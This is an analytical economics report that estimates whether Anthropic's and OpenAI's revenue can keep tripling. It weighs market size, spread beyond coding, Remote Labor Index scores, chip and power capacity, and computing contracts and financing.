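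Anthropic's $40 trillion figure is twice Erdil's $20 trillion estimate for remote work, and about 80% of the $50 trillion that Potlogea and Ho estimate all the world's workers earn. Either Anthropic counts many jobs that people can't do from home, or one of these estimates is badly off. The difference has little effect on an extrapolation, since revenue that triples every year grows from $20 trillion to $40 trillion in less than eight months.

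The share of the market that AI companies can collect matters more. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes making knowledge workers more productive, which suggests a much smaller opportunity than replacing them. If AI made them 20% more productive, the gain would be worth $8 trillion a year. If AI companies kept a tenth of that, they would earn $800 billion a year.

*Anthropic的30万亿美元叙事* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经, argues that the wages an employer saves by using AI do not all become revenue for the AI company. The employer may keep much of the savings as profit. Cloud companies and specialist software firms take a share, and competition passes some of the rest on to customers through lower prices. The article describes an entrepreneur who had a team of 20 two years ago and now gets more done with a core team of two and Claude Code. If the other 18 people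 would have cost $1.8 million a year and the entrepreneur spent $60,000 a year on AI, the AI company and its suppliers would collect about 3% of the wages saved.

Earlier companies captured very little of the markets they claimed. Uber's revenue was $44 billion in 2024, or 0.7% of the $6 trillion market it had claimed. Its customers paid $163 billion, including what drivers and restaurants received, which was still less than 3%. The office rental company WeWork claimed a $3 trillion market in 2019. Its revenue in 2022 was $3.2 billion, about 0.1% of that, and it filed for bankruptcy a year later.

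Uber's small share of its addressable market doesn't mean AI companies will capture equally little. But Uber wouldn't have grown any faster if it had said its market was ten times as large. An addressable market is at best an upper limit, and a limit of $40 trillion is so far above today's revenue that it gives no reason to expect growth of 3× a year instead of 1.5×.

### Falling prices and harder tasks

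The argument for an expanding market assumes that AI companies keep earning money from older kinds of work while new ones open up, but competition may prevent that. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so once such a model can do a task well, many companies can offer the same service and push the price toward the cost of computing. Total spending on that task could then rise or fall, as spending on light did. Sacra notes that Cursor built one of its models on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Brunicki likewise expects cheaper models designed for particular industries to limit Anthropic's share of the market.

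A lab can avoid the worst of this competition by staying ahead. AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text. Sacra lists Anthropic's prices per million output tokens as $10 for Sonnet 5.5, $20 for Opus 5.5 and $50 for Fable 5.1. Customers who choose Fable therefore think its extra ability is worth paying five times Sonnet's price for at least some of their work.

So far, price cuts have slowed Anthropic's growth only a little. Without the $600 million reduction that Nolan reports, its revenue would have grown 52% in the third quarter instead of 47%. The cuts lowered revenue by about 3.4%. If Anthropic made similar cuts every quarter, usage would have to grow about 3.4× a year for revenue to grow 3×.

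Harder tasks may be a bigger obstacle, because they cost more to attempt and to check. Suppose a five-day programming project is worth $8,000, using the AI costs $1,000, and checking the result costs $2,000. The employer comes out ahead only if the AI succeeds more than 37.5% of the time. If the AI has an 80% chance of getting each day's work right, and one bad day ruins the project, it will succeed only 33% of the time, and the employer will lose money on average by using it.

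If the daily rate rises to 85%, however, the AI completes 44% of projects and becomes worth using. So long tasks need much more reliable models, but a small gain in reliability can open up a large market. Cost can also shrink a market, and Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* describes organizations that have already cut back on AI for this reason.

Even when a model is good enough, businesses have to reorganize before they can use it fully. Sacra cites a report that the accounting firm PwC cut an insurance underwriting process from 10 weeks to 10 days. Savings of that size usually require a business to change who does what, and a new model doesn't remove that need. Slow reorganization makes each S-curve take longer to reach its ceiling but doesn't lower the ceiling. But to keep tripling their revenue, AI companies would need to add $7 trillion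 in the fourth year, so customers would have to redirect spending equal to about 6% of world output within 12 months.

Physical work may also limit how quickly AI's output can be used. A model can propose a new drug in a day, but researchers still have to make it and test it on patients. The $20 trillion threshold remains possible because it counts only remote jobs. But physical work could reduce demand for some of those jobs, since a drug company has little use for ten times as many ideas if it can't test them.

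### Why OpenAI's revenue stalled

People inside OpenAI mainly blamed its flat revenue in October and November 2026 on the poor reception of its new model, GPT-6.2. *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that both consumers and businesses had increased their spending less than OpenAI expected. One early tester quoted by Forlini "genuinely hated" parts of GPT-6.2 and preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, but praised GPT-6.2's ability to operate a computer.

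The insiders may be right, but they have a reason to prefer this explanation, because a company can fix a bad model in its next release but can do much less about customers who already have all the AI they want. OpenAI's advertising makes the weakness look slightly worse. 박 reports that ChatGPT ads bring in $3 billion a year, and OpenAI says that business is growing rapidly. If ad revenue grew in October and November while total revenue stayed flat, OpenAI's other revenue must have fallen a little.

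Anthropic's run rate rose 14% in October, so a general lack of demand is unlikely. The positions were reversed in the third quarter, when Anthropic's growth slowed sharply and OpenAI did well. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic slowed partly because users disliked several versions of Opus, the way it retained data from Fable put some customers off, and OpenAI had released an impressive rival. In both periods, the lab with the less popular models grew more slowly.

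This supports the view that revenue follows capability, but only in a limited sense. Customers with a choice between two labs pick the better model, but that doesn't tell us whether they would spend more in total if both models improved. OpenAI's run rate was about $12 billion below what it had expected, while Anthropic's rose by $10 billion in October alone. Much of the revenue OpenAI had hoped for may have gone to Anthropic. The market still expanded in October, when the labs' combined run rate grew about 8% even though OpenAI's was flat.

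The stall also shows that diffusion does little to protect an individual lab. The whole market might keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving, as You and Bye expect. But a business that adopts AI this month can pick whichever lab is ahead, and Fried notes that many of Anthropic's customers pay by usage, without multi-year commitments.

Labs have to win much of their revenue again with each generation of models. Cape Fear Advisors reports that models released in the six months to September 2026 earned more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Older models therefore earned less than $3.4 billion, down from $4.7 billion in the first quarter, when they earned all of Anthropic's revenue. Many customers would no doubt have kept using the older models if Anthropic had released nothing better, but some would have left for OpenAI.

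Unsuccessful releases could delay the date when the labs' combined revenue reaches $20 trillion. Suppose the labs release a new generation of models twice a year, and each successful generation multiplies their combined revenue by 1.73, so revenue triples each year. Growing from $130 billion to $20 trillion would take about nine successes in a row, or 4.6 years. If one generation in four added nothing, revenue would grow 2.3× a year on average, and reaching $20 trillion would take about 6.1 years. The delay should be shorter if only one lab fails at a time, because its customers can switch to the other. It would be much longer if the labs ran into the same technical obstacle and all their models stopped improving.

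## Whether revenue from coding tools and chat subscriptions can spread to the wider economy

Coding agents probably drove much of the growth in AI revenue in 2026, but programming is too small a market to bring that revenue near $20 trillion. The world's professional programmers earn roughly $1.8 trillion a year in total. If AI revenue keeps tripling, it will pass a quarter of that around the end of 2027, so most further growth would have to come from other work. Many office workers already use AI, but their employers still spend little on it.

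### Who pays Anthropic

In February 2026, Claude Code had a revenue run rate above $2.5 billion, about 18% of Anthropic's $14 billion total, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026). Anthropic does not divide its revenue into coding and everything else, and coding's true share was probably higher, because the Claude Code figure leaves out programmers who use Claude through other companies' tools, such as Cursor.

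Some people use Claude Code for work that isn't programming. Anthropic's economic researchers followed its use over seven months and found that the share of sessions spent debugging fell by nearly half. People increasingly used it to run software, analyze data and write documents that contained no code.

Spending per person shows the gap between coding and other work more clearly. Users of the business plan Claude Enterprise who don't write code spend less than $75 a month on average, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). GeekPark's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026) reports that the top 5% of Enterprise users on Claude Code spend about 20 times as much, which would be up to $1,500 a month. Customers pay for every token, and a coding agent can work through a large program for hours, using far more tokens than someone who asks for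 a few summaries a day.

The table shows other ways of dividing Anthropic's revenue, based on its prospectus. The categories overlap.

| Source of revenue | Share of Anthropic's revenue | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Usage fees | 79% | January to September 2026 |
| Subscriptions, individual and business | 21% | January to September 2026 |
| Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft | About 48% | January to June 2026 |
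| Customers worth at least $100,000 a year | 74% | Year to September 2026 |
| Five largest customers | About 25% | January to September 2026 |
| Five largest customers | 21% | July to September 2026 |

According to Sacra's figures, customers who each spent more than $100,000 over the year spent $26.1 billion in total, or about $2.2 million each. The other roughly 40 million customers spent an average of about $230.

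Anthropic has become less dependent on its largest customers. In 2025, two of them each provided 12% of its revenue, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. Anthropic did not name them, but QbitAI's *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (2026) reports that some investors guess they were the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot. No customer provided more than 10% in the first nine months of 2026. The five largest provided 21% of revenue in the third quarter, and their share over the full nine months implies about 29% in the first half. Revenue is therefore spreading to more customers, though many of the new ones may also be buying Claude for their programmers.

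Sales through the big cloud companies rose from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to nearly half. The cloud companies keep about 16 cents of each dollar, according to 龙. The cloud is a sales channel, not a separate kind of demand, but it could help AI spread because an insurer that already rents computers from Amazon can add Claude to the same bill without negotiating with a new supplier.

Many customers can also cut their usage or cancel with little or no notice, according to Kahn (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. At the end of September, customers had signed contracts for $13.8 billion in revenue that Anthropic had not yet earned, according to Sacra. That is about two months of revenue at October's pace.

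Some customers were already complaining about their bills in the spring. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), a consultant describes a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. The story is secondhand, and the sum is hard to believe because it equals about an eighth of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the second quarter. Despite the complaints, customers as a whole spent more in the third quarter.

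### Who pays OpenAI

OpenAI started with consumers. Willison points out in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026 but only 50 million paying consumer subscribers. At $20 a month each, those subscribers would bring in $12 billion a year.

Chat subscriptions have a fairly low ceiling. ChatGPT passed a billion weekly users by August. If every one of them paid $20 a month, OpenAI would collect $240 billion a year, less than twice what the two labs earn now and about 1% of $20 trillion. Advertising could bring in money from people who won't subscribe, but ChatGPT's ads earn only about $3 billion a year so far. The advertising group WPP Media estimated worldwide advertising revenue at about $1.1 trillion in 2025. Anthropic has no plan to sell ads, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*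 (Rijo, 2026).

Businesses provided more than half of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that new models, price cuts and a bigger push into AI agents helped revenue recover that quarter. Willison argues that agents such as Claude Code and Codex gave Anthropic and OpenAI a product that businesses will pay a lot for, which chat had not done. OpenAI has not published how much of its business revenue comes from coding, so its shift from consumers to businesses may largely be a shift from chat to coding.

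### A ceiling for coding

A simple estimate of the most that AI companies could earn from programming is:

coding revenue = number of developers × average pay × share of pay spent on AI

The research firm SlashData counted 36.5 million professional developers worldwide in early 2025. Other counts are lower, partly because their definitions of the job are narrower.

Average pay is harder to estimate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median for US software developers at $133,080 in May 2024, but most developers live in countries where pay is far lower. If a fifth of them earned the US median and the rest averaged $30,000, the worldwide average would be about $50,000. That gives total pay of about $1.8 trillion a year.

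The heaviest Claude Code users spend $1,500 a month, or $18,000 a year, which is about 14% of the median US developer's pay. If employers everywhere spent the same share of developers' pay on AI, coding revenue would be about $250 billion a year.

The table shows the ceiling for other shares. The last column gives the date when Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue from all sources would reach that amount if it kept tripling from $130 billion.

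| Share of developers' pay spent on AI | Coding revenue | Share of the $20 trillion threshold | Date when the labs' total revenue reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $90 billion | 0.5% | Already passed |
| 10% | $180 billion | 0.9% | Early 2027 |
| 25% | $460 billion | 2.3% | End of 2027 |
| 50% | $910 billion | 4.6% | Summer 2028 |
| 100% | $1.8 trillion | 9% | Spring 2029 |

Coding could therefore support perhaps one more year of tripling. At that rate, the labs' revenue would be about $1.2 trillion by autumn 2028, nearly two thirds of everything programmers earn. This is also the worldwide equivalent of Greenblatt's threshold for adding a fifth to US GDP, the lowest of the proposed thresholds. Coding revenue could reach it only if AI took over most programming and the labs charged nearly as much as programmers do.

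A factor-of-two error in the pay estimate would make little difference. Even if all 36.5 million developers earned the US median, their pay would total $4.9 trillion, less than a quarter of the $20 trillion threshold.

A bigger objection is that today's payroll may not limit spending on software. Lower prices could raise total spending, as may have happened with light in 19th-century Britain. People who are not programmers now commission software by describing it in ordinary language, and their spending would not come out of programmers' pay. But for coding alone to reach $20 trillion, the world would have to spend about 11 times as much on programming as it now pays programmers.

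The research firm Gartner has estimated that there are more than a billion knowledge workers, meaning people who work mainly with information. For revenue from a billion of them to reach $20 trillion a year, employers would have to spend $20,000 a year on each, or about $1,700 a month. That is slightly more than Anthropic's business customers now spend on their heaviest Claude Code users. The current upper limit for other Enterprise users is $75 a month, which would bring in $900 billion a year from a billion workers.

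### Use outside software

People already use AI for many kinds of work. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, sorts sampled conversations by the occupation whose tasks they resemble. In the first report, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), Handa and colleagues found that 37% of conversations involved computer and mathematical tasks, although only about 3% of US workers have such jobs. In the January 2026 report, these tasks still made up about a third of conversations in the Claude app and nearly half of use by businesses that connect to the model directly.

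Those shares barely moved, but the range of other uses widened. In early 2025, people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 36% of occupations. Adding the data from later reports raised this to 49%. The increase shows only that somebody has tried Claude on those tasks, not that most people in the occupation use it.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) found that only 4.2% of messages from consumer accounts were about programming, and around 73% were unrelated to paid work. ChatGPT's use had thus spread far beyond software by mid-2025, but most of these users had free accounts or paid a flat monthly fee, so their extra messages earned OpenAI little or nothing.

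Official surveys show that more businesses are using AI. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20% of EU firms with at least 10 employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024. In 2024, about 49% of EU information and communication firms used AI, compared with about 6% of construction firms. In the US, the Census Bureau estimated that about 9% of businesses used AI to produce goods or services in mid-2025, up from less than 4% in autumn 2023.

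These surveys count a firm as an AI user whether it pays for one chatbot account or runs thousands of agents. They are useful for finding industries that have hardly started using AI, but the adoption they measure could double while revenue hardly grew.

Business spending on AI was concentrated in coding in 2025. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic, estimated that businesses spent $4.0 billion that year on AI coding tools and $1.5 billion on AI products made for healthcare, the largest industry in its breakdown. Healthcare employs many times more people than software development does.

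Consulting firms can give many employees access to AI before spending heavily on it. Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, according to Sacra. If Deloitte paid $75 a month for each employee, Anthropic would earn about $420 million a year, roughly half a percent of its revenue run rate. At $1,500 a month, it would earn $8.5 billion. Getting existing customers to delegate long tasks would add much more revenue than winning more customers like Deloitte.

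Anthropic's main attempt to expand beyond coding is Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that it released as a preview in January 2026. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, told Fortune (2026) that the company tests new abilities on technical customers before offering them more widely. Anthropic reports that Cowork's adoption outpaced Claude Code's at the same age. This is encouraging, but Anthropic had about nine times as much revenue when Cowork came out as when Claude Code did, so a new product would spread faster in 2026 even if a smaller fraction of customers wanted it.

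### The Remote Labor Index

Low spending on AI outside software could mean that AI is still bad at the work, or that customers aren't yet using what it can do. The Remote Labor Index helps distinguish between these explanations because it tests AI on real freelance projects, most of which aren't programming.

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index*. They collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as video production, architecture, product design and data analysis. The typical project took a freelancer about 11 hours, and the average price was about $630. An AI agent gets the same instructions and files that the freelancer had. Human evaluators compare the two results and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The score is the percentage of projects on which the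 AI's work passes.

In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. Many of its failures were basic, such as corrupted files or videos that were far too short. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

A higher success rate raises the amount a client can sensibly spend on an attempt. Suppose cheap and expensive projects are equally likely to succeed, and a client whose attempt fails loses only the AI fee and the time spent checking the result. At a success rate of 2.5%, trying the AI on an average $630 project is worthwhile only if the fee and the checking together cost less than $16. At 41.3%, the limit is about $260. Many clients could now make money by giving such projects to AI, which hardly anyone could have done a year ago.

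The index still measures an easier problem than replacing a freelancer. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required talking to the client or working in a team, so the agents never had to find out what a vague request meant. A score of 41.3% also means that most attempts fail, and a client who has no freelancer's version to compare against may not notice the failure. An architect, for example, would have to check the AI's drawings carefully, which could cost more than the AI itself.

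Even so, a rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months is strong evidence that AI's progress extends beyond code. Spending hasn't had time to respond. The figure of less than $75 a month dates from the third quarter of 2026, before Fable 5.2 came out.

### Is code a special case?

Code has several advantages for AI that most office work lacks. A programmer can often check code by running automatic tests, which cost almost nothing and catch many errors. AI companies can use the same tests to train their models, by rewarding code that passes. Nearly everything a coding agent needs is text on a computer, and huge amounts of example code are public. A marketing plan has no equivalent test, because nobody knows for months whether it worked, and even then the cause may be unclear.

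Programmers are also unusually willing customers. They like new tools, can install them without help, and often have managers who understand them. Hospitals and many other businesses would have to reorganize before adopting AI tools.

Some of the demand comes from within the AI industry. Cursor buys Claude to build a product that it sells to programmers, some of whom work at other AI companies. Fried reports that 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $2 billion, came from customers who broke its rules. Some outside experts believe that many of them were using Claude's answers to train competing models, a practice known as distillation. If investment in AI fell, these purchases would fall too. But they are only part of the revenue, because Anthropic has thousands of large customers, including half of the Fortune 500.

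Code could be the first of many markets because software controls most office work. An agent that can write and run a program can also clean up a spreadsheet, reconcile two sets of accounts or produce a chart from a database, without needing a separate ability for each. Two findings by Anthropic's researchers fit this argument. Use of Claude Code shifted toward data analysis and documents, and the estimated value of typical tasks rose by about 25% on average over seven months, with increases in almost every kind of work. The researchers estimated this value by comparing the tasks with freelance job postings.

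Some work in other occupations is also partly checkable. Accounts have to balance, and a lawyer can compare a contract with a list of the clauses a client requires. These tasks are the most likely to follow coding soon. Work that depends on persuading people or judging what a client really wants will probably take longer, and the Remote Labor Index doesn't test that kind of work.

Anthropic's existing business customers have increased their spending faster than analysts expected. Before Anthropic published its accounts, PitchBook (2026) estimated its net revenue retention at 140%, with an upper limit of 170%. The actual figure was about 900%. GeekPark notes that this excludes individual Pro and Max subscribers. If much of the increase came from legal, finance or marketing departments, it would be good evidence that revenue is spreading to the wider economy, but Anthropic does not break the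 increase down by department.

On balance, the evidence favors some spread of AI revenue beyond coding, mainly because AI has improved so much at other work. It doesn't yet show that the new markets will be large enough, or grow quickly enough, to keep revenue tripling once growth in coding revenue slows.

### Figures that could settle it in 2027

Several numbers should make the answer clearer within a year. The dividing lines in the table are rough judgments.

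| Figure | Latest value | Would suggest spread | Would suggest code is special |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly spending per Claude Enterprise user who doesn't use Claude Code | Under $75 | Above $200 | Still under $100 |
| Revenue from office agents a year after release | Not published | Above $2.5 billion a year | Below $1 billion a year |
| Best score on the Remote Labor Index | 41.3% | Above 70%, with rising sales of non-coding products | Above 70%, with flat sales of non-coding products |
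| Anthropic and OpenAI's combined run rate in autumn 2027 | $130 billion in autumn 2026 | About $390 billion, with coding less than half | Below $250 billion, with coding more than half |

The most useful figure is spending per user outside coding, because it depends on both AI's ability and customers' willingness to use it. Falling costs per task will hold this figure down. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. After another cut of that size, a user would have to give the AI five times as many tasks for spending to triple.

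But this average could be misleading. If a bank gave Claude to 50,000 more employees who used it lightly, spending per user would fall even as revenue rose. Anthropic would need to publish the number of these users as well.

The earliest test is for office agents. To match Claude Code, Anthropic's Cowork would have to reach about $2.5 billion a year in revenue by January 2027, a year after its preview release. Outsiders may never learn whether it does, because Anthropic began merging Cowork with the ordinary Claude app in September.

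## Limits set by computing capacity and finance

However much AI customers want, labs can sell only what their chips can run. Revenue is therefore the product of two numbers:

revenue = computing capacity in use × revenue per unit of capacity

For revenue to triple in a year, the growth factors of computing capacity and revenue per unit of capacity must multiply to 3. Chipmakers have been increasing the computing power they sell by about 2.5× a year. At that pace, revenue can keep tripling if each unit of capacity earns about 20% more every year. For revenue to grow 10× a year, each unit would have to earn four times as much as it did the year before.

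### Revenue per chip

Researchers usually measure capacity in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) compares chips by their peak rate of 8-bit operations. By this measure, one Google TPUv7 chip counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents.

In the April 2025 article for Epoch AI, Erdil estimated that the AI industry earned about $10,000 a year per H100-equivalent. That figure had stayed roughly constant since ChatGPT's release, even though models had improved enormously, so revenue growth had come from adding chips. Erdil saw no reason to expect the figure to rise dramatically before AI automated the economy, and thought it might fall by 2030.

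The table repeats the calculation for the two leading labs. The capacity figures up to 2025 come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The last row is based on the assumption that capacity has since grown 3× to 4× a year.

| Date | Labs | H100-equivalents | Revenue run rate | Revenue per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | OpenAI | 0.1 million | $2 billion | $20,000 |
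| End of 2024 | OpenAI | 0.4 million | $5.5 billion | $14,000 |
| End of 2025 | OpenAI | 1.7 million | $21 billion | $12,000 |
| End of 2025 | Both | 2.7 million | $30 billion | $11,000 |
| October 2026 | Both | 7 to 9 million | $130 billion | $15,000 to $19,000 |

Revenue per chip was still close to Erdil's figure at the end of 2025 and has since risen by between a third and three quarters. Anthropic seems to account for the whole increase. On the same assumptions, its revenue per H100-equivalent has roughly tripled to between $25,000 and $32,000, while OpenAI's is $9,000 to $12,000, no more than before.

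Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing costs rose from $0.69 in the last quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). It fell to about $1.70 in the third quarter, when computing costs reached $9.9 billion, or 58% of revenue (TMTPost, *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%*, 2026). From the last quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew 8.3×, its computing costs grew about 3.4×, and its revenue per dollar of computing grew about 2.5×.

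A commenter on Larsen's forecast had anticipated this, pointing out that Anthropic could not grow 10× in 2026 without earning more per unit of computing, and would probably have to triple that figure in 2027 to do it again. If revenue grew tenfold in another year while computing costs tripled, the ratio of revenue to computing costs would rise from the third quarter's 1.7 to 5.7. Computing would then cost only 18% of revenue, and after one more such year only 5%. A rival could charge far less and still make a profit, so competition would probably end this kind of growth even if customers kept wanting more AI. Revenue could triple each year without higher margins, as long as computing costs also tripled.

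A lab can also earn more per chip by moving chips from research to serving customers. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving its models to customers and $9.7 billion on computing for research and development. The sum exceeds the total implied by Anthropic's quarterly figures, so the $9.7 billion may include the $2.4 billion. Either way, only a fifth to a quarter of the spending went to serving customers. If there were enough demand, using all of it for customers could multiply revenue by four or five, but the lab could do this only once and would have to stop developing new models.

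### How fast capacity can grow

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Counting operations alone understates recent progress in serving customers, because running a model also depends on how quickly chips can access memory and exchange data with each other. Li accounts for these factors in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6×. Each H100-equivalent could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Revenue per H100-equivalent would rise if the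 price per unit of work fell by less than 44%.

Anthropic and OpenAI can also expand their computing capacity faster than the world's total grows by renting a larger share of it. They probably used 15% to 20% of working AI capacity at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, two labs that start with 20% and quadruple their capacity every year while the world's triples would have about 80% after five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the total. They might not get that far, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent capacity to them, sell competing AI products and could keep scarce capacity for themselves (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

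Chip factories are one possible limit on the total. Greenblatt expected them to run out of capacity for AI around 2029, but gave no calculation. AI chips compete with phone and computer chips for capacity in the most advanced factories, so AI can grow faster than the factories do until it uses nearly all of that capacity. If AI now uses a third of it, its needs grow 70% a year (about as fast as cloud companies' investment), and the factories expand 15% a year, AI would fill them in autumn 2029. With a current share of a fifth, the date would be around the start of 2031, and with a half, autumn 2028. These inputs are illustrative, but they make Greenblatt's date plausible.

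If chip factories were full, growth in computing power would slow but not stop. If factory space grew 15% a year and chips delivered 30% more computing power for the same space each year, sales of new computing power would still grow 1.5× a year. So far, the factories have kept expanding AI production. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which makes Google's TPU chips with outside manufacturers, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

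Memory may run short sooner, especially for agents. A model working on a long task has to keep a record of everything it has read and written, which takes up fast memory that only a few companies make. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* projects a shortage mainly for these long tasks if current trends continue.

Data centers also need electricity. Key Context's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* describes a memo in which OpenAI reported 1.9 gigawatts of capacity in 2025, three times as much as a year earlier, and planned 30 gigawatts by 2030. If that means the end of 2030, capacity would grow only 1.7× a year. OpenAI's computing power has grown about a third faster per year than its power capacity, because newer chips use less energy per operation. If that continued, its computing power would grow about 2.3× a year. Even OpenAI's plan therefore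 wouldn't provide enough capacity to triple revenue every year if revenue per chip stayed constant.

Local opposition could make such plans harder to carry out. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centers in 10 US states in November 2026, and voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them. Developers can often build elsewhere, but finding another site with a large power connection takes time. Opposition in the US matters a great deal because about 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up there, according to Epoch AI.

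A shortage of chips limits AI use more than it limits revenue. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens was growing about 10× a year while supply grew 3× to 4×. Sellers who cannot meet demand can raise prices, which would increase revenue per chip. AI chip rental prices rose about 30% in early 2026. But Anthropic cut its prices in the third quarter while paying extra for short-term capacity, so competition can keep a lab from passing higher costs on to customers.

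### What $1 trillion and $20 trillion would require

If AI companies earn $15,000 of revenue per H100-equivalent, the low end of the current range, they would need about 67 million H100-equivalents to earn $1 trillion and 1.3 billion to earn $20 trillion. The AI chips bought worldwide by the end of 2026 will total roughly 53 million H100-equivalents if sales have kept growing 2.5× a year.

The cost can be estimated from the data center that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI estimates that it has about 700,000 H100-equivalents, uses 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion, or $50,000 and 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The table assumes that Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue triples every year from $130 billion and that capacity grows equally fast, so two thirds of the chips arrive in the final year. The rows with improving chips assume that a dollar buys 30%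 more computing power each year and a kilowatt runs 33% more.

| | $1 trillion of revenue | $20 trillion of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Date reached | Late summer 2028 | Mid-2031 |
| Capacity needed | 67 million H100-equivalents | 1.3 billion |
| Investment in the final year, at today's cost | $2.2 trillion | $44 trillion |
| Investment in the final year, with improving chips | $1.4 trillion | $13 trillion |
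| Power, at today's efficiency | 105 gigawatts | 2,100 gigawatts |
| Power, with improving chips | 60 gigawatts | 560 gigawatts |

The scenario in the first column looks difficult but possible. Epoch AI expected worldwide investment in AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. Spending $1.4 trillion two years later would therefore not require investment to grow faster, but the two labs would need most of the total.

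Investing $13 trillion in AI and supplying it with 560 gigawatts of power would transform the economy before AI had earned $20 trillion. The investment is about an eighth of today's world output, and the power is more than the average electricity use of the United States. If investment kept growing 70% a year from $1 trillion, it would reach about $11 trillion by mid-2031, so the unprecedented growth in revenue would depend on unprecedented growth in investment. Epoch AI doubts that investment can grow this fast unless AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

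Higher revenue per chip would reduce these requirements proportionally. If capacity grew 2.5× a year instead of 3×, revenue per H100-equivalent would have to be about $35,000 for total revenue to reach $20 trillion on the same date. Anthropic appears to earn only slightly less than that per H100-equivalent now, so a shortage of chips alone doesn't rule out the date.

### How revenue and computing feed each other

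In the feedback loop that You and Bye describe, labs spend revenue on chips to train better models, which bring in more revenue. According to You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic's computing costs have grown about 4× a year and OpenAI's about 3×.

Revenue cannot pay for all of the new data centers, because they have to be built before customers can use them. If the labs' annualized revenue tripled in a year to $1 trillion, they would collect about $600 billion during that year, less than half of the $1.4 trillion that the new capacity would cost. Investors would have to lend the rest, or cloud companies would have to pay for it and charge the labs rent later.

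Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that finance is unlikely to be the next obstacle. Investors committed nearly $50 billion to equipment and buildings for Anthropic, under a plan Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Broadcom promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the $34.5 billion for chips if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders charged 5.75% interest on most of that protected debt and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without protection. This modest gap suggests that lenders did not consider Anthropic very likely to default.

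### How the loop could run backwards

A lab that expects rapid growth signs contracts for computing years in advance, but its customers can leave much sooner. EconoTimes puts Anthropic's commitments at $900.9 billion, about 11 times its annual revenue run rate of $81 billion. Of these commitments, $70.7 billion falls due in the year from October 2026, and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Payments from autumn 2027 to the end of 2030 would therefore average about $117 billion a year, considerably more than the current run rate.

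If computing remained at 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need about $200 billion a year in revenue to pay these bills, 2.5 times its current pace. Revenue growing 1.5× a year would reach that level in early 2029, so Anthropic doesn't need to keep tripling its revenue.

If revenue stopped growing, however, Anthropic would lose about $66 billion a year from autumn 2027, with its other operating costs at their third-quarter rate of roughly $30 billion a year. Tully reports that Anthropic had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, and Tully expected it to raise another $100 billion by selling shares. Together, these would cover the losses for about three years. Anthropic could also cancel some contracts, such as its $1.25-billion-a-month deal with SpaceX, which either side can end on 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing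 Deal* (2026). But Tully finds that about 70% of its main contracts by value are non-cancellable.

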